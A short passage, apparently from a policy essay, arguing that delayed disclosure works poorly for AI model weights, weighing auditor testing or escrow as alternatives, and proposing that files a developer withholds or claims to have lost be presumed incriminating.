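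Delayed disclosure is of little use for model weights, because revealing the committed weights would mean publishing the model, which few developers would accept after 90 days. An auditor could test a copy, or an independent body could hold one in escrow, but the public would have to trust their findings.

A law would also have to presume that any file a developer refuses to reveal or claims to have lost is incriminating, because otherwise a developer with something to hide would withhold or delete the file.
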